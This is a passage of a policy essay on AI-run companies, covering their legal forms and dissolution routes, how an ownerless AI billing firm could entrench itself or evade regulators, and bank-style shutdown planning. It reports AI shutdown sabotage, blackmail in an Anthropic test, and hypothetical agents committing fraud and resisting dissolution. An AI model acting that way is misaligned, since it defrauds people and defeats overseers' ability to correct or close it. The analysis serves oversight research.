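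The draft gives AICs perpetual existence, but the act that creates them expires after 36 months. Each firm would have to finish its test within 24 months and stop offering the product soon afterwards. The draft does not dissolve the company at that point or specify what it becomes when the act expires. Legislators could still deal with any companies that remain, because the draft reserves their power to amend or repeal the law for every existing AIC. States adopted the same precaution after the *Dartmouth* decision.

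### Argentina's automated company

On May 29, 2026, Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill for a general company law that would cover automated companies. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reported that the bill would replace a law in force since 1972 and had raised objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

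The government's May draft of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. Such a company must declare this in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name.

The definition depends on whether humans do the work, but the difficulty arises when humans don't make the decisions. Andon Market would not qualify because its shop assistants are human, even though Luna manages them. A warehouse full of machines could qualify even if its owner approved every purchase.

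An automated company would have one or more owners, either people or other companies, named in its charter. Lending one's name to a hidden owner would be forbidden, and both parties would face unlimited liability. This is a sensible precaution against sham owners, but it does not cover a manager who approves whatever the software proposes.

An automated company pays for the harm its software causes out of its own assets, but the article on automated companies requires no minimum capital. A firm with $10,000 that did $1 million of damage could pay only 1% of it. However, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft lets a judge or arbitrator hold a company's owners responsible if they use it to break the law, even without proof that they intended fraud.

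The owners of an automated company can dissolve it. A court can also dissolve it for unlawful activity, at a party's request or on its own initiative, but only if crime is the company's continuing and principal business. No criminal conviction is necessary. A court probably couldn't dissolve a trading firm on this ground if it earned a third of its income from fraud, whereas Delaware's draft allows an AIC to be dissolved if its activities are merely unlawful.

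Argentina's penalties are harsher once a court does act. Whatever remains after the debts are paid goes to public education. The owners and managers are jointly liable for any debts the company can't pay, though making managers liable will not achieve much if the manager is software. Owners who prove they acted in good faith escape both the forfeiture and the liability.

The bill stalled over the winter. On August 11, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the government's allies had restarted the committee debate despite criticism. A week later the government backed down. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) described the change as the end of automated companies without human participation, and said automated companies would need a responsible person.

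That may overstate it. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas*, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, spoke of "responsables físicos" (actual people). But she also said the aim was for a company's governing body to include at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, which might itself rely on software. Any requirement for a human would then have to come from existing law, which, El Cronista reported, does not recognize a company without either people or legal persons represented by humans. The final wording matters a great deal, and the bill was still in committee in late August.

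A separate bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies. Its title mentions human responsibility, and its subjects include identifying firms' real owners.

### A-corps

The March 2026 paper *How to Count AIs* begins with a different problem, which is how to identify an AI agent that causes harm. If a thousand copies of an agent are placing orders online and one cheats a supplier, the supplier may be unable to tell which copy did it or who was using it. The copies can also merge or disappear before anyone sues.

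The paper proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI runs. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The supplier would then have a company to sue and a way to trace the humans behind it. The agents would also have a reason to keep dishonest copies out, because a lawsuit would cost the A-corp money that they control.

Scholars have proposed the A-corp, but no statute provides for it. If a legislature created A-corps under ordinary company rules, the human owners could vote to dissolve one, and the attorney general could ask a court to do so. The owners would have little reason to close a profitable A-corp, but there would be people able to do it. Whether people kept that power would depend largely on whether the law required a human at the end of every chain of ownership or only a registered shareholder.

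### Organizations that run on a blockchain

Quinn notes that several states already have laws for firms governed by software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Most of these laws concern decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose rules are blockchain programs, called smart contracts, that carry out decisions automatically. People who hold a DAO's digital tokens usually vote on changes.

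A 2021 Wyoming law let a DAO register as an LLC managed by either its members or an algorithm. The law allowed management by algorithm only if the smart contracts could be updated, which gave members a way to correct the software. A DAO dissolved if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year, or if the secretary of state ordered it to dissolve because it no longer had a lawful purpose. The one-year rule clears away abandoned projects but would not dissolve a DAO whose AI agent traded every day.

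Argentina's bill has a chapter on DAOs. El Día reported that the original version recognized organizations that could operate wholly or partly on their own.

A DAO that doesn't register can still be sued. In 2021 the founders of a company that ran a cryptocurrency trading service handed control to a group of token holders, later called Ooki DAO. One founder suggested that this would put the service beyond regulators' reach. The federal agency that oversees derivatives sued the DAO anyway. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 a judge imposed a penalty of about $644,000 and ordered its website shut down. The order could remove the website, but smart contracts on a public blockchain can keep running without one. If a DAO is registered, officials can at least dissolve it as a legal person.

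### Why a ban on AI personhood may miss these firms

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Each law also covers things such as animals or bodies of water, so legislators were probably thinking about campaigns for the rights of nature as much as about companies.

Such a ban stops a court from treating Luna as the tenant of a shop. It does not obviously affect an LLC that signs the lease and follows Luna's decisions, because the LLC is already a legal person and Luna claims no rights of its own. Bayern's method relies on this kind of arrangement to give software the practical abilities of a person without asking anyone to recognize it as one. A court could read a ban more broadly and treat a company without humans as an AI. It would then have to decide how much human involvement a company needs to count as genuine, and many ordinary shell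 companies have very little.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 goes further and would forbid AI to own property or to serve as a company's director, officer or manager. The ban would rule out an Ohio version of the AIC, but it would be much harder to apply to a bakery whose human president approves forty of its AI agent's proposals with one click.

Bans on particular activities can be easier to enforce. A Delaware act effective in April 2026 bars nonhuman entities from being licensed as nurses or physicians, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act lets Delaware keep software out of these professions while it considers letting software run companies. An AI-run clinic could still hire licensed humans, but the people treating patients would have licenses that the state could revoke.

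### Which form is easiest to dissolve?

The table compares the main legal forms for firms run by AI. Only the Wyoming law is a statute written for such firms. The Delaware and Argentine entries describe drafts, and the two LLC arrangements rely on an untested reading of existing law.

| Form | Who owns it | Who manages it | Who pays for harm | Who can dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC without members | Nobody | Software, under the operating agreement | The company | The attorney general, through a court, for abuse; the 90-day rule, if it applies |
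| Two LLCs that own each other | Each other | Software, under both agreements | Each company for its own acts | The attorney general, through a court, for abuse |
| Delaware AIC | One person or company, but not another AIC | An AI agent | The AIC; the owner in cases such as fraud | The owner; a court, for cause, if a creditor or official asks; the Secretary of State during the trial |
| Argentine automated company | One or more named people or companies | Software, with a responsible person or company if the August change is adopted | The company; its owners in some cases | The owners; a court, if crime is its continuing and main business |
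| A-corp | Humans | AI | The company | Its owners and the attorney general, if ordinary company law applies |
| Wyoming DAO, 2021 law | Its members | The members or an algorithm | The organization | Members who manage it, by vote; the secretary of state, if it has no lawful purpose |

The AIC would be the easiest to dissolve, especially during the trial. Its owner and three kinds of outsider can all start the process, and a shortage of capital is much easier to prove than abuse. Much of this would remain if the AIC became permanent, because the court's power is in the part of the bill that creates the company, while the Secretary of State's power to act alone is in the part that sets up the trial.

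The pair of LLCs would be the hardest to dissolve. It has no owner who might tire of it, die or go bankrupt, and the 90-day rule doesn't apply. Only an attorney general would be likely to act, and would first have to discover that the pair existed. An AIC must name its owner in a public filing and carry "AIC" in its name, but an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate of formation doesn't have to name its members, so two LLCs that owned each other would look like any other companies on the register.

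## Which routes an AI-run firm could use

Two LLCs that own each other might be hard to dissolve, but no attorney general would try to dissolve a pair that did nothing. Suppose that such a pair runs a billing business for 300 hospitals, about one in twenty US hospitals. Its AI agents read patients' records, send claims to insurers, contest refused claims and record payments. A human founded the business, but no human now owns, manages or works for it.

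If each hospital collects $100 million a year, the firm handles $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day. It rents its computers, owes almost nothing and has $20 million in the bank. Then an insurer discovers that the agents have been charging for longer appointments than patients had, and an attorney general considers asking a court to dissolve the firm.

### An official who would rather not sue

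The billing firm can get this protection on its first day. It only needs a charter from a state whose attorney general rarely uses the power to revoke charters, and it doesn't need size, political friends or any humans.

The billing firm would still have less protection than the NRA had. Justice Cohen spared the NRA partly for the sake of its members, and the billing firm has none. He also preferred narrower remedies than dissolution. A judge can normally keep the company in existence and put someone else in charge, but that would be awkward here because a receiver would have to rely on the agents that had sent the false bills. The receiver who took over the sugar business in Puerto Rico had workers who knew how to run it.

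One determined attorney general could end this protection by filing a case.

### Hospitals that need to be paid

The billing firm's customers protect it. It has hardly any lenders, so it would gain little from the expectation of a government rescue that helps a big bank. If five rival companies could each take on ten of its hospitals a month, moving all 300 would take six months. A hospital with enough cash for 40 days would miss its payroll in the second month if it were still waiting to move. All 300 hospitals would contact the attorney general before the first hearing.

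A criminal case would frighten the hospitals just as much. If a company is convicted of defrauding Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, federal health officials must exclude it from federal health programs for at least five years, and the exclusion extends to billing services. A conviction would therefore destroy the firm's core business, the danger Markoff told prosecutors to look for. Prosecutors would probably offer a deferred prosecution agreement instead.

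The firm can become this important without human owners or staff. Hospitals that hire it will dismiss their own billing clerks, and after a few years they may have nobody left who can do the work. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, rival accounting firms could hire its accountants, but the billing firm has no staff for rivals to hire. But a rival that also uses AI might not need to hire anyone. It could take on hospitals much faster than ten a month, limited mainly by the time it takes to connect to each hospital's records.

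Strong rivals would do the most to weaken this protection. So would hospitals that had rehearsed a change of supplier.

### Political allies

The billing firm would make a poor national champion. Governments protected Rolls-Royce, Alstom and General Motors because air forces depended on their engines or because voters worked in their factories. A politician who saved the billing firm could not claim to have saved any jobs. Officials might object to a foreign company buying millions of patients' records, but they would be content for an American rival to take over the work.

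The firm could still benefit from its customers' political allies. A hospital, for example, is often the largest employer in its town, and legislators listen when its managers call.

Regulatory capture is more promising. In Stigler's account, an industry offers politicians votes and money. The billing firm has no employees to vote, but it has money. Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI running a company would inherit the company's right to spend on elections. Courts have not settled whether a company with no humans in it keeps that right. The Supreme Court defended corporate election spending in *Citizens United* (2010) partly by describing corporations as associations of citizens.

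The firm's agents might also be good at lobbying. Techdirt reported in July 2026 on four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems did better than champion debaters, even when the debaters chose the subject, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. They also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. But the people in these experiments had no strong reason to distrust whoever was talking to them, whereas an official reviewing a fraud case knows what the company wants and can ask the other side.

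Information is the firm's best asset with regulators. The firm knows more about how 300 hospitals bill than any state agency does, and an agency might come to depend on its data, as the Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing's engineers. The firm can't offer regulators a career, although it could pay former officials as consultants.

Insurers would probably stop it. Stigler's theory works best when each victim loses too little to complain, but false medical bills cost a few large insurers a great deal, and those insurers have their own data and lobbyists.

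### A legal form and a willing state

The billing firm already has a legal form built to last, and it needed a human founder only at the start. If American courts rejected its pair of LLCs, the firm would have to find another jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands already recognizes decentralized autonomous organizations. Argentina is less welcoming than its publicity suggests. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, that its bill on AI-run companies still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

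A firm with a foreign charter would still have to satisfy American banks' identity checks. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to find out which people ultimately own or control a company, as *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) explains. In the United States, a bank must normally identify at least one individual who controls the company, even if nobody owns a large share. Hospitals' lawyers would also want to know who was behind a supplier that read patient records.

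A company could satisfy a bank by naming someone who controls nothing. Byrnes, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, expects laws against AI-run companies to fail because AI can make every decision while a human frontman signs the paperwork. This argument is persuasive for rules that require only a signature. But a frontman also makes the firm vulnerable, because police can question that person, who may talk if frightened.

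### How the routes rank

For the billing firm, the routes rank as follows, from most to least useful:

1. **Customers' dependence.** The firm gets it simply by selling a useful service, and it can discourage even an attorney general who badly wants to act.
2. **Disuse of charter revocation.** It costs nothing, but it lasts only until one official decides to sue.
3. **A durable legal form.** It leaves no owner to close the firm, but a court could reject it and banks could refuse to deal with it.
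4. **Regulatory capture.** The firm has money and information, but insurers would fight it.
5. **National champion status.** The firm employs nobody and makes nothing that a government can't buy elsewhere.
6. **An implicit guarantee.** The firm would first have to borrow so much that its failure threatened its lenders.

How these routes rank depends on the business. A leading AI developer would probably put national champion status near the top, because officials already talk about such companies as a national advantage over China. A trading firm with large debts and few customers would gain more from an implicit guarantee than from others depending on it.

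The gap between dependence and the other routes is the most reliable part of this ranking. The Change Healthcare attack showed how quickly hospitals suffer when a payment system stops, whoever runs it. The order of the middle three routes is less certain because no firm without human owners or staff has tried any of them on this scale.

### Machine corporations

Companies run by people used all six routes, so none of the routes requires software. Software adds the ability to copy a company's management at almost no cost.

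In *The Rights Monster*, published on December 2, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against legal personhood for AI. They call a company run entirely by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp. Like LoPucki, they worry about companies that have legal rights but nobody a court could imprison. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI.

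*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a main scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges at once, moves any assets regulators could reach into sister companies, and creates more companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person overwhelms an online system with fake identities, but here the identities are real companies with the right to sue.

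The sugar and oil trusts also moved their business into new companies, which took months or years, but software could fill in the forms for such a move in an afternoon.

Lawsuits would be harder to file than this scenario suggests. An agent can draft a thousand challenges overnight, but a corporation generally can't represent itself in an American court. It needs a licensed lawyer, who has to sign the papers and can face penalties for frivolous ones. The billing firm would have to find lawyers willing to risk their licenses.

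Courts have long been able to undo a transfer that a company made to keep its money out of a creditor's reach. The creditor can often request this for up to four years afterwards, but has to find the money first. A chain of 50 sister companies in several countries would make that search long and expensive. A judge could avoid most of this trouble by freezing the accounts before the firm knows about the case.

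Copies of a company cost more than copies of software. Byrnes imagines one person starting 100,000 businesses at once. If each were a Delaware LLC paying $300 a year, the owner would owe the state $30 million annually. But a thousand would cost $300,000 a year, which the billing firm could easily afford. Computing power sets a much looser limit on the number of agents available to run these companies. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world could soon run nearly 2 billion agents at the upper end, assuming cheap models.

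Hoel and Aguirre also expect prosecutors to struggle with evidence. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended. An M-corp's intentions would be in its agents' reasoning logs, which might run to billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people can't easily read. Human fraudsters rarely write down their reasoning, so readable logs would help a prosecutor who had software to search them, but unreadable logs would be far less useful than human witnesses.

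A disposable company could also protect another company. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a "suicidal corporation" that breaks the law for the company that created it and then ceases to exist. Officials could easily dissolve such a company, but its creator would want them to. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies, describes a similar business in which small companies supply unscrupulous AI services. They go bankrupt when a client's crimes come to light, but on average their owners have still made money.

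### Staff who can quit

Most companies need their employees' cooperation, and employees can refuse an order, tell a journalist or leave. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring back Sam Altman by threatening to leave. An AI-run firm replaces employees with agents, so whoever controls the agents doesn't have to persuade staff to cooperate.

Insiders matter especially in medical billing, because outsiders rarely see both the patient's treatment and the bill, but the billing firm has no clerk who could start a fraud suit. American law pays whistleblowers between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers from a fraud suit they started. In fiscal year 2024, such suits produced about $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the government recovered under its main civil fraud law.

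An AI agent might also refuse to send a false bill, because developers train their models to refuse crimes. But copies of one model may all make the same decision, so adding copies may not make it more likely that one reports the fraud. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting the fraud in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the firm instead uses 100 copies of a model, each with the same 2% chance, and they all make the same decision, the chance is still 2%.

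Both figures overstate the contrast, because clerks who work together influence one another and copies of a model can behave differently when they see different records. Using several developers' models would restore some of the variety, though the firm might have no reason to pay for it.

Staff can restrain a company, but they can also protect it, as Alstom's workers protected the Belfort factory. The billing firm loses the people most likely to protest against its closure when it removes its staff.

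### When breaking the law pays

The billing firm's fraud can be profitable on average even if the courts work properly. Suppose the false charges bring in $10 million, officials have a 20% chance of catching the firm, and a court could seize all $20 million of its assets. The expected penalty is 20% of $20 million, or $4 million, which leaves an average profit of $6 million.

A larger fine wouldn't help, because a court that ordered the firm to pay $200 million could still collect only $20 million. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly argues that damages against a self-driving car with its own legal personality would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Markovic notes that since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm on its own. The rule will help victims win cases, but it can't increase what a poor company can pay.

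In general, an offence pays if the gain is larger than p × A, where p is the chance of detection and A is the amount a court can take. If a firm with $20 million of assets could gain $10 million from an offence, officials would need a better than 50% chance of catching it to deter it. With a 20% chance of detection, the firm would need to have more than $50 million that a court could take for the same offence to be deterred.

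The threat of prison works differently because it falls on a person who usually gets only a small part of the gain. Suppose a human manager would earn a $100,000 bonus from the fraud. A 20% chance of prison outweighs that bonus for anyone who would pay more than $500,000 to avoid prison. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that courts trace software's actions to the people behind it. But if the founder has resigned and the firm's two LLCs own only each other, courts have no person to trace those actions to.

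Prison is a weaker threat in practice than on paper. Prosecutors charged no HSBC executive over the money laundering that the bank admitted in 2012. A large human-run company may therefore weigh penalties much as the billing firm does. BP's record suggests that fines did not deter it for years. The difference is that officials could threaten BP's managers more seriously if they chose to.

Dissolution can fill part of the gap. Suppose the billing firm's future profits are worth $40 million today. A court can't seize profits the firm hasn't made yet, but dissolving the firm would destroy them. If the firm could be dissolved, it would have $60 million at stake, and a 20% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $12 million. This is more than the $10 million gain, so the offence would no longer be profitable on average.

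This works only if dissolution ends the business. If a successor entity running the same agents signs up the same hospitals a week later, the $40 million isn't lost and the expected loss drops back to $4 million. If the firm also moves $15 million to a sister company before the judgment, and nobody recovers it, the expected loss falls to $1 million.

### What the firm still depends on

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use similar reasoning in *How to Count AIs* to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that an AI needs money, energy and above all computing power to pursue any goal, so an AI that holds these through a company will take care not to lose them in a lawsuit. They expect companies with reckless agents to run out of money and disappear.

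The arithmetic supports this for a company with a lot to lose. If the billing firm owned a $100 million data center that a court could seize, the expected penalty would exceed the gain from the fraud. But a court would find little to seize from a company that rents everything. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require such companies to have human owners, so their argument doesn't show that an ownerless one would behave well.

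But renting has its own risks. The billing firm would stop within minutes if its cloud provider closed its account. A model's developer can also cut off access. When Anthropic disabled two of its models in June 2026, every business that used them needed a replacement. The firm could avoid depending on a developer by using a freely available model, but it would still need somebody's computers to run it.

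*Ascended Economy?*, a speculative essay from 2016, imagines a company that escapes even this dependence. The company is an automated ride service that takes payment in bitcoin and offers a bounty to anyone who lends it processing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but the service would continue unless they also arrested its drivers and passengers. This is plausible if customers don't mind dealing with an anonymous program, but a hospital could not pay such a program without breaking privacy rules, and no insurer would accept its claims.

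A copied company would face the same obstacle. Copying the billing firm's agents takes minutes, but the copy has no contracts, bank account or permission to send claims. All 300 hospitals would have to agree to deal with it. Unfortunately, customers' dependence makes a successor much easier to create. The hospitals might agree quickly because they would be desperate to get paid and the copy would already understand their records.

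The agents may also be less capable than the example assumes. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested leading models on some of Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two averaged 65% on the researchers' scoring. In a November round, Hong found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82% (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Mollick similarly judged Fable 5.2 often as good as a human expert but well behind in parts of many tasks (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026).

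These tests are weaker evidence about billing than about politics. An insurer accepts or refuses each claim, so a billing agent quickly learns whether it got the claim right. Epoch's tasks depended more on judgment, as lobbying a legislature or planning a defense against dissolution would. An AI-run firm might therefore become essential to its customers before it was good at protecting itself. Performance also improved from October to November, so poor judgment is not a reliable obstacle.

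### Would the AI defend the firm?

The billing firm's agents might not care whether it survives. Employees have salaries and reputations tied to their company, but a model that runs in thousands of companies loses nothing when one closes. An agent that follows instructions would readily wind up the firm on a court's order if it had been told to obey courts.

A related question is whether a model will resist being switched off itself. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested this by giving models simple math problems and warning them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

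Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that o3 sabotaged its shutdown because its instructions didn't make clear whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When they told it plainly that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions. Some still resisted, and in the worst case a model sabotaged the shutdown in 97% of runs.

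The same year, Anthropic researchers tested models in a fictional company. The models read staff emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no similar case in real use.

Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages describe only older ones. Newer incidents also leave open whether agents would defend a company. Vendo refused to terminate itself in 2026, but staff were trying to trick it. The Hugging Face attack shows only that agents can get past a barrier.

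The confusion that Rajamanoharan and Nanda identified is still a useful warning, because an agent can resist dissolution without wishing to survive. If its instructions are to get every hospital's claims paid and nobody has told it what to do about a court order, it may treat the order as an obstacle. This would be easier to fix than a real desire for self-preservation because an owner or developer could write better instructions, but the billing firm has no owner to do so.

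### Who wants the firm to last

Three causes could make the billing firm hard to dissolve, and all three would look much the same to an attorney general in court.

The agents might resist dissolution on their own initiative, by contesting the case or moving money. There is little evidence that current systems would do this for a company. If it happened, the developer would be the most useful party to contact, since the same model would probably be running other companies too.

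Owners are a much more familiar cause of entrenchment. If the billing firm still had an owner, that person could tell the agents to fight every case and hide the assets, then blame the software. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts" in this way. The sugar trust's owners and Mylan's managers entrenched their companies without AI, and any owner with the same motive could now use AI to do it more cheaply. If investigators could prove who gave the instructions, there would at least be a person to sue or prosecute.

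The hospitals' dependence would protect the firm even if nobody had planned it. The agents could cooperate fully with the court and the founder could have forgotten the company existed, but the attorney general would still hesitate to dissolve the firm because 300 hospitals had nobody else to send out their bills. Punishing someone would not help the hospitals. They would have the same problem if the firm had never sent a false bill and had run out of money.

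## Planning a shutdown that keeps services running

If the billing firm were a bank, officials would have a well-practised way to close it. American regulators have closed more than 500 banks since 2008, and most customers could use their accounts again by the next business day. The regulators use a process called resolution, which closes or restructures a failing firm while its essential services continue. Shareholders usually lose everything, but the accounts and cards keep working under another company.

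### Closing a bank over a weekend

Planning for a shutdown starts years before it happens. A large bank has to write a resolution plan, or living will, which sets out how officials could break up the bank if it failed. The plan covers the services that customers can't do without, the staff and computer systems that those services depend on, and the likely buyers.

A typical American closure then goes like this:

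1. While the bank is still open, the FDIC quietly invites healthy banks to bid, compares their offers and chooses a buyer.
2. On Friday evening, the authority that chartered the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC announces the sale the same evening.
3. Over the weekend, staff from the FDIC and the buyer take over the offices and computers and prepare to reopen. Trading partners can't cancel most financial contracts because of the failure until Monday evening.
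4. By Monday the branches are open under the buyer's control. The old bank's shareholders and many of its lenders stay behind with the receiver, who may take years to settle their claims.

When a large bank fails too quickly for the FDIC to collect bids beforehand, the agency may have to collect and compare them over the weekend. If it gets no acceptable bid, it can create a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controls until it finds a buyer.

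When a bank is too large for anyone to buy in a weekend, officials can use bail-in, which turns debt into shares so that creditors bear the losses. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, funded by $70 billion of deposits, $20 billion of bonds and $10 billion from shareholders, and then loses $18 billion, which wipes out the shareholders' $10 billion. Officials cancel the bonds and give the bondholders all the shares, which are now worth $12 billion ($82 billion of assets minus the $70 billion owed to depositors). The bondholders have lost $8 billion, the depositors have lost nothing, and the bank can keep operating.

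### Credit Suisse and the American failures of 2023

Swiss regulators had a plan like this for Credit Suisse, one of the world's thirty or so most important banks. The plan included a bail-in of more than 50 billion francs of bonds. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, the government did not use the plan. On March 19, it announced that the bank's larger rival, UBS, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government used emergency powers to avoid a shareholder vote and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. UBS gave up that guarantee in August without using it.

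The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international group of regulators, concluded that it could have worked. Nobody tried the plan, so we can't know who was right. But a plan that officials are afraid to use does little to make a firm easier to close. The takeover also left Switzerland with one bank, UBS, whose assets were about twice the country's yearly output, and which would be even harder to sell in a weekend.

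The takeover also reversed the usual order of losses, in which shareholders lose their money before bondholders do. Shareholders received 3 billion francs, while the regulator wrote off 16 billion francs of a risky type of bond. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan only three months before it failed. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, March 9, 2023, and asked for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning without a buyer. On Sunday they promised to protect every depositor, and on Monday a bridge bank opened. The FDIC offered the bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay to keep it running. First Citizens, a bank in North Carolina, bought most of the business two weeks later.

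The FDIC first estimated its loss at about $20 billion, which it recovered from other banks through a special charge. When First Republic failed that May, the FDIC sold it overnight to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank.

Services therefore continued in all these cases. Regulators did worse at making large creditors bear losses and at stopping the biggest banks from getting bigger. For a billing firm with almost no debts, their record of keeping services running matters more.

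### Lighter rules for living wills

American regulators have since moved to relax planning requirements. In January 2026 Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, called for a rethink that might end the filing of living wills with the FDIC (Hill, 2026, *OCC's Gould Takes Aim At Resolution Planning 'Industry'*). In June the FDIC proposed letting banks file less often and raising the asset threshold for filing from $50 billion to $100 billion (Roland, 2026, *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements*). The FSB, by contrast, still supports stronger planning, according to Patomak's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*.

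The higher threshold would still have covered Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and Signature Bank, the three large American banks that failed in 2023. But under the proposal, banks would no longer have to describe the results of exercises that tested their plans, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*. This change is more worrying because, while long descriptions of how a bank governs its planning may well be useless in a crisis, a failed exercise shows officials what to fix.

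Britain has taken the opposite approach for small banks, which often have too few bonds for a bail-in. A law passed in May 2025 lets the Bank of England charge the banking industry for the cost of making a small failed bank fit to sell.

### Bulb Energy

Britain has a similar process for energy suppliers. When a small supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, normally moves its customers to another company within days. It did this many times in 2021, when dozens of suppliers collapsed after a jump in wholesale gas prices. According to a UK Parliament paper, the supplier Bulb had 1.5 million customers, too many for this method.

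In November 2021 a court put the energy supplier Bulb into special administration under the Energy Act 2011. Its administrators had to keep energy supplies going at the lowest reasonable cost and then either rescue the company or transfer its business, whereas ordinary administrators work mainly for a company's creditors. According to Mills & Reeve's *Court upholds sale of Bulb to Octopus Energy*, the administrators could not rescue Bulb, so they invited bids and Octopus Energy won. Bulb's customers moved to Octopus in December 2022 under a transfer scheme, which let the administrators hand over the whole business at once. Three rival suppliers challenged the sale in court and lost.

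Octopus paid £113 million for the customers, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023). The government had lent Bulb money to buy energy at market prices, so taxpayers would lose if prices rose. In November 2022, official forecasters expected the government to spend £6.5 billion in total. Prices then fell, and by early 2023 the National Audit Office reported a figure of £3.02 billion. The administrators and their advisers expected to charge about £60 million (The Independent), or £40 per customer.

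The government got nearly all of its money back. Octopus Energy, which has an interest in making the deal look good, says it made its last repayment on September 30, 2024, and calculates that the government made about £1.5 billion, mostly because energy prices fell. Earlier that year officials still expected a shortfall of about £6 million, Utility Week reported. That is 0.2% of £3.02 billion, and the government can recover any shortfall from energy suppliers, who would presumably pass it on to households. If prices had risen, the same process could have cost billions.

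Bulb remained a legal entity after its business ended. The Gazette's *Notice of Intended Dividends* (2025) gave unsecured creditors until April 30, 2025, to submit claims, more than two years after the customers had left. An attorney general could treat the billing firm the same way, by moving the hospitals first and dissolving the company later.

### Suppliers that many firms share

If hundreds of banks run on a technology supplier's computers, that supplier can be just as hard to close as Bulb, which sold energy to households. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes a cloud outage in October 2025 that disrupted numerous financial firms at once.

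The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, puts most of the duty to plan for a supplier's shutdown on its customers. A bank or insurer must have a tested exit plan for any technology supplier that supports one of its critical functions. It must identify an alternative and work out how to move its data there. The contract must provide for that data to be returned in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes. It must also set a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the customer moves.

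The Act also puts a group of critical suppliers under the direct oversight of European authorities. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using one of these suppliers, but must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. This power would be very useful to an attorney general facing the billing firm, because it can end most of a supplier's business on a timetable without dissolving the supplier.

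The EU securities regulator's *List of designated CTPPs* (ESMA, 2025) names 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, SAP, IBM and Bloomberg. Officials considered how easily customers could replace each one, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

Since July 13, 2026, the Bank of England and two other regulators have overseen Britain's first four critical third parties, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The oversight covers only the resilience of their services to British financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that there is no limit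 on how many suppliers the government may designate.

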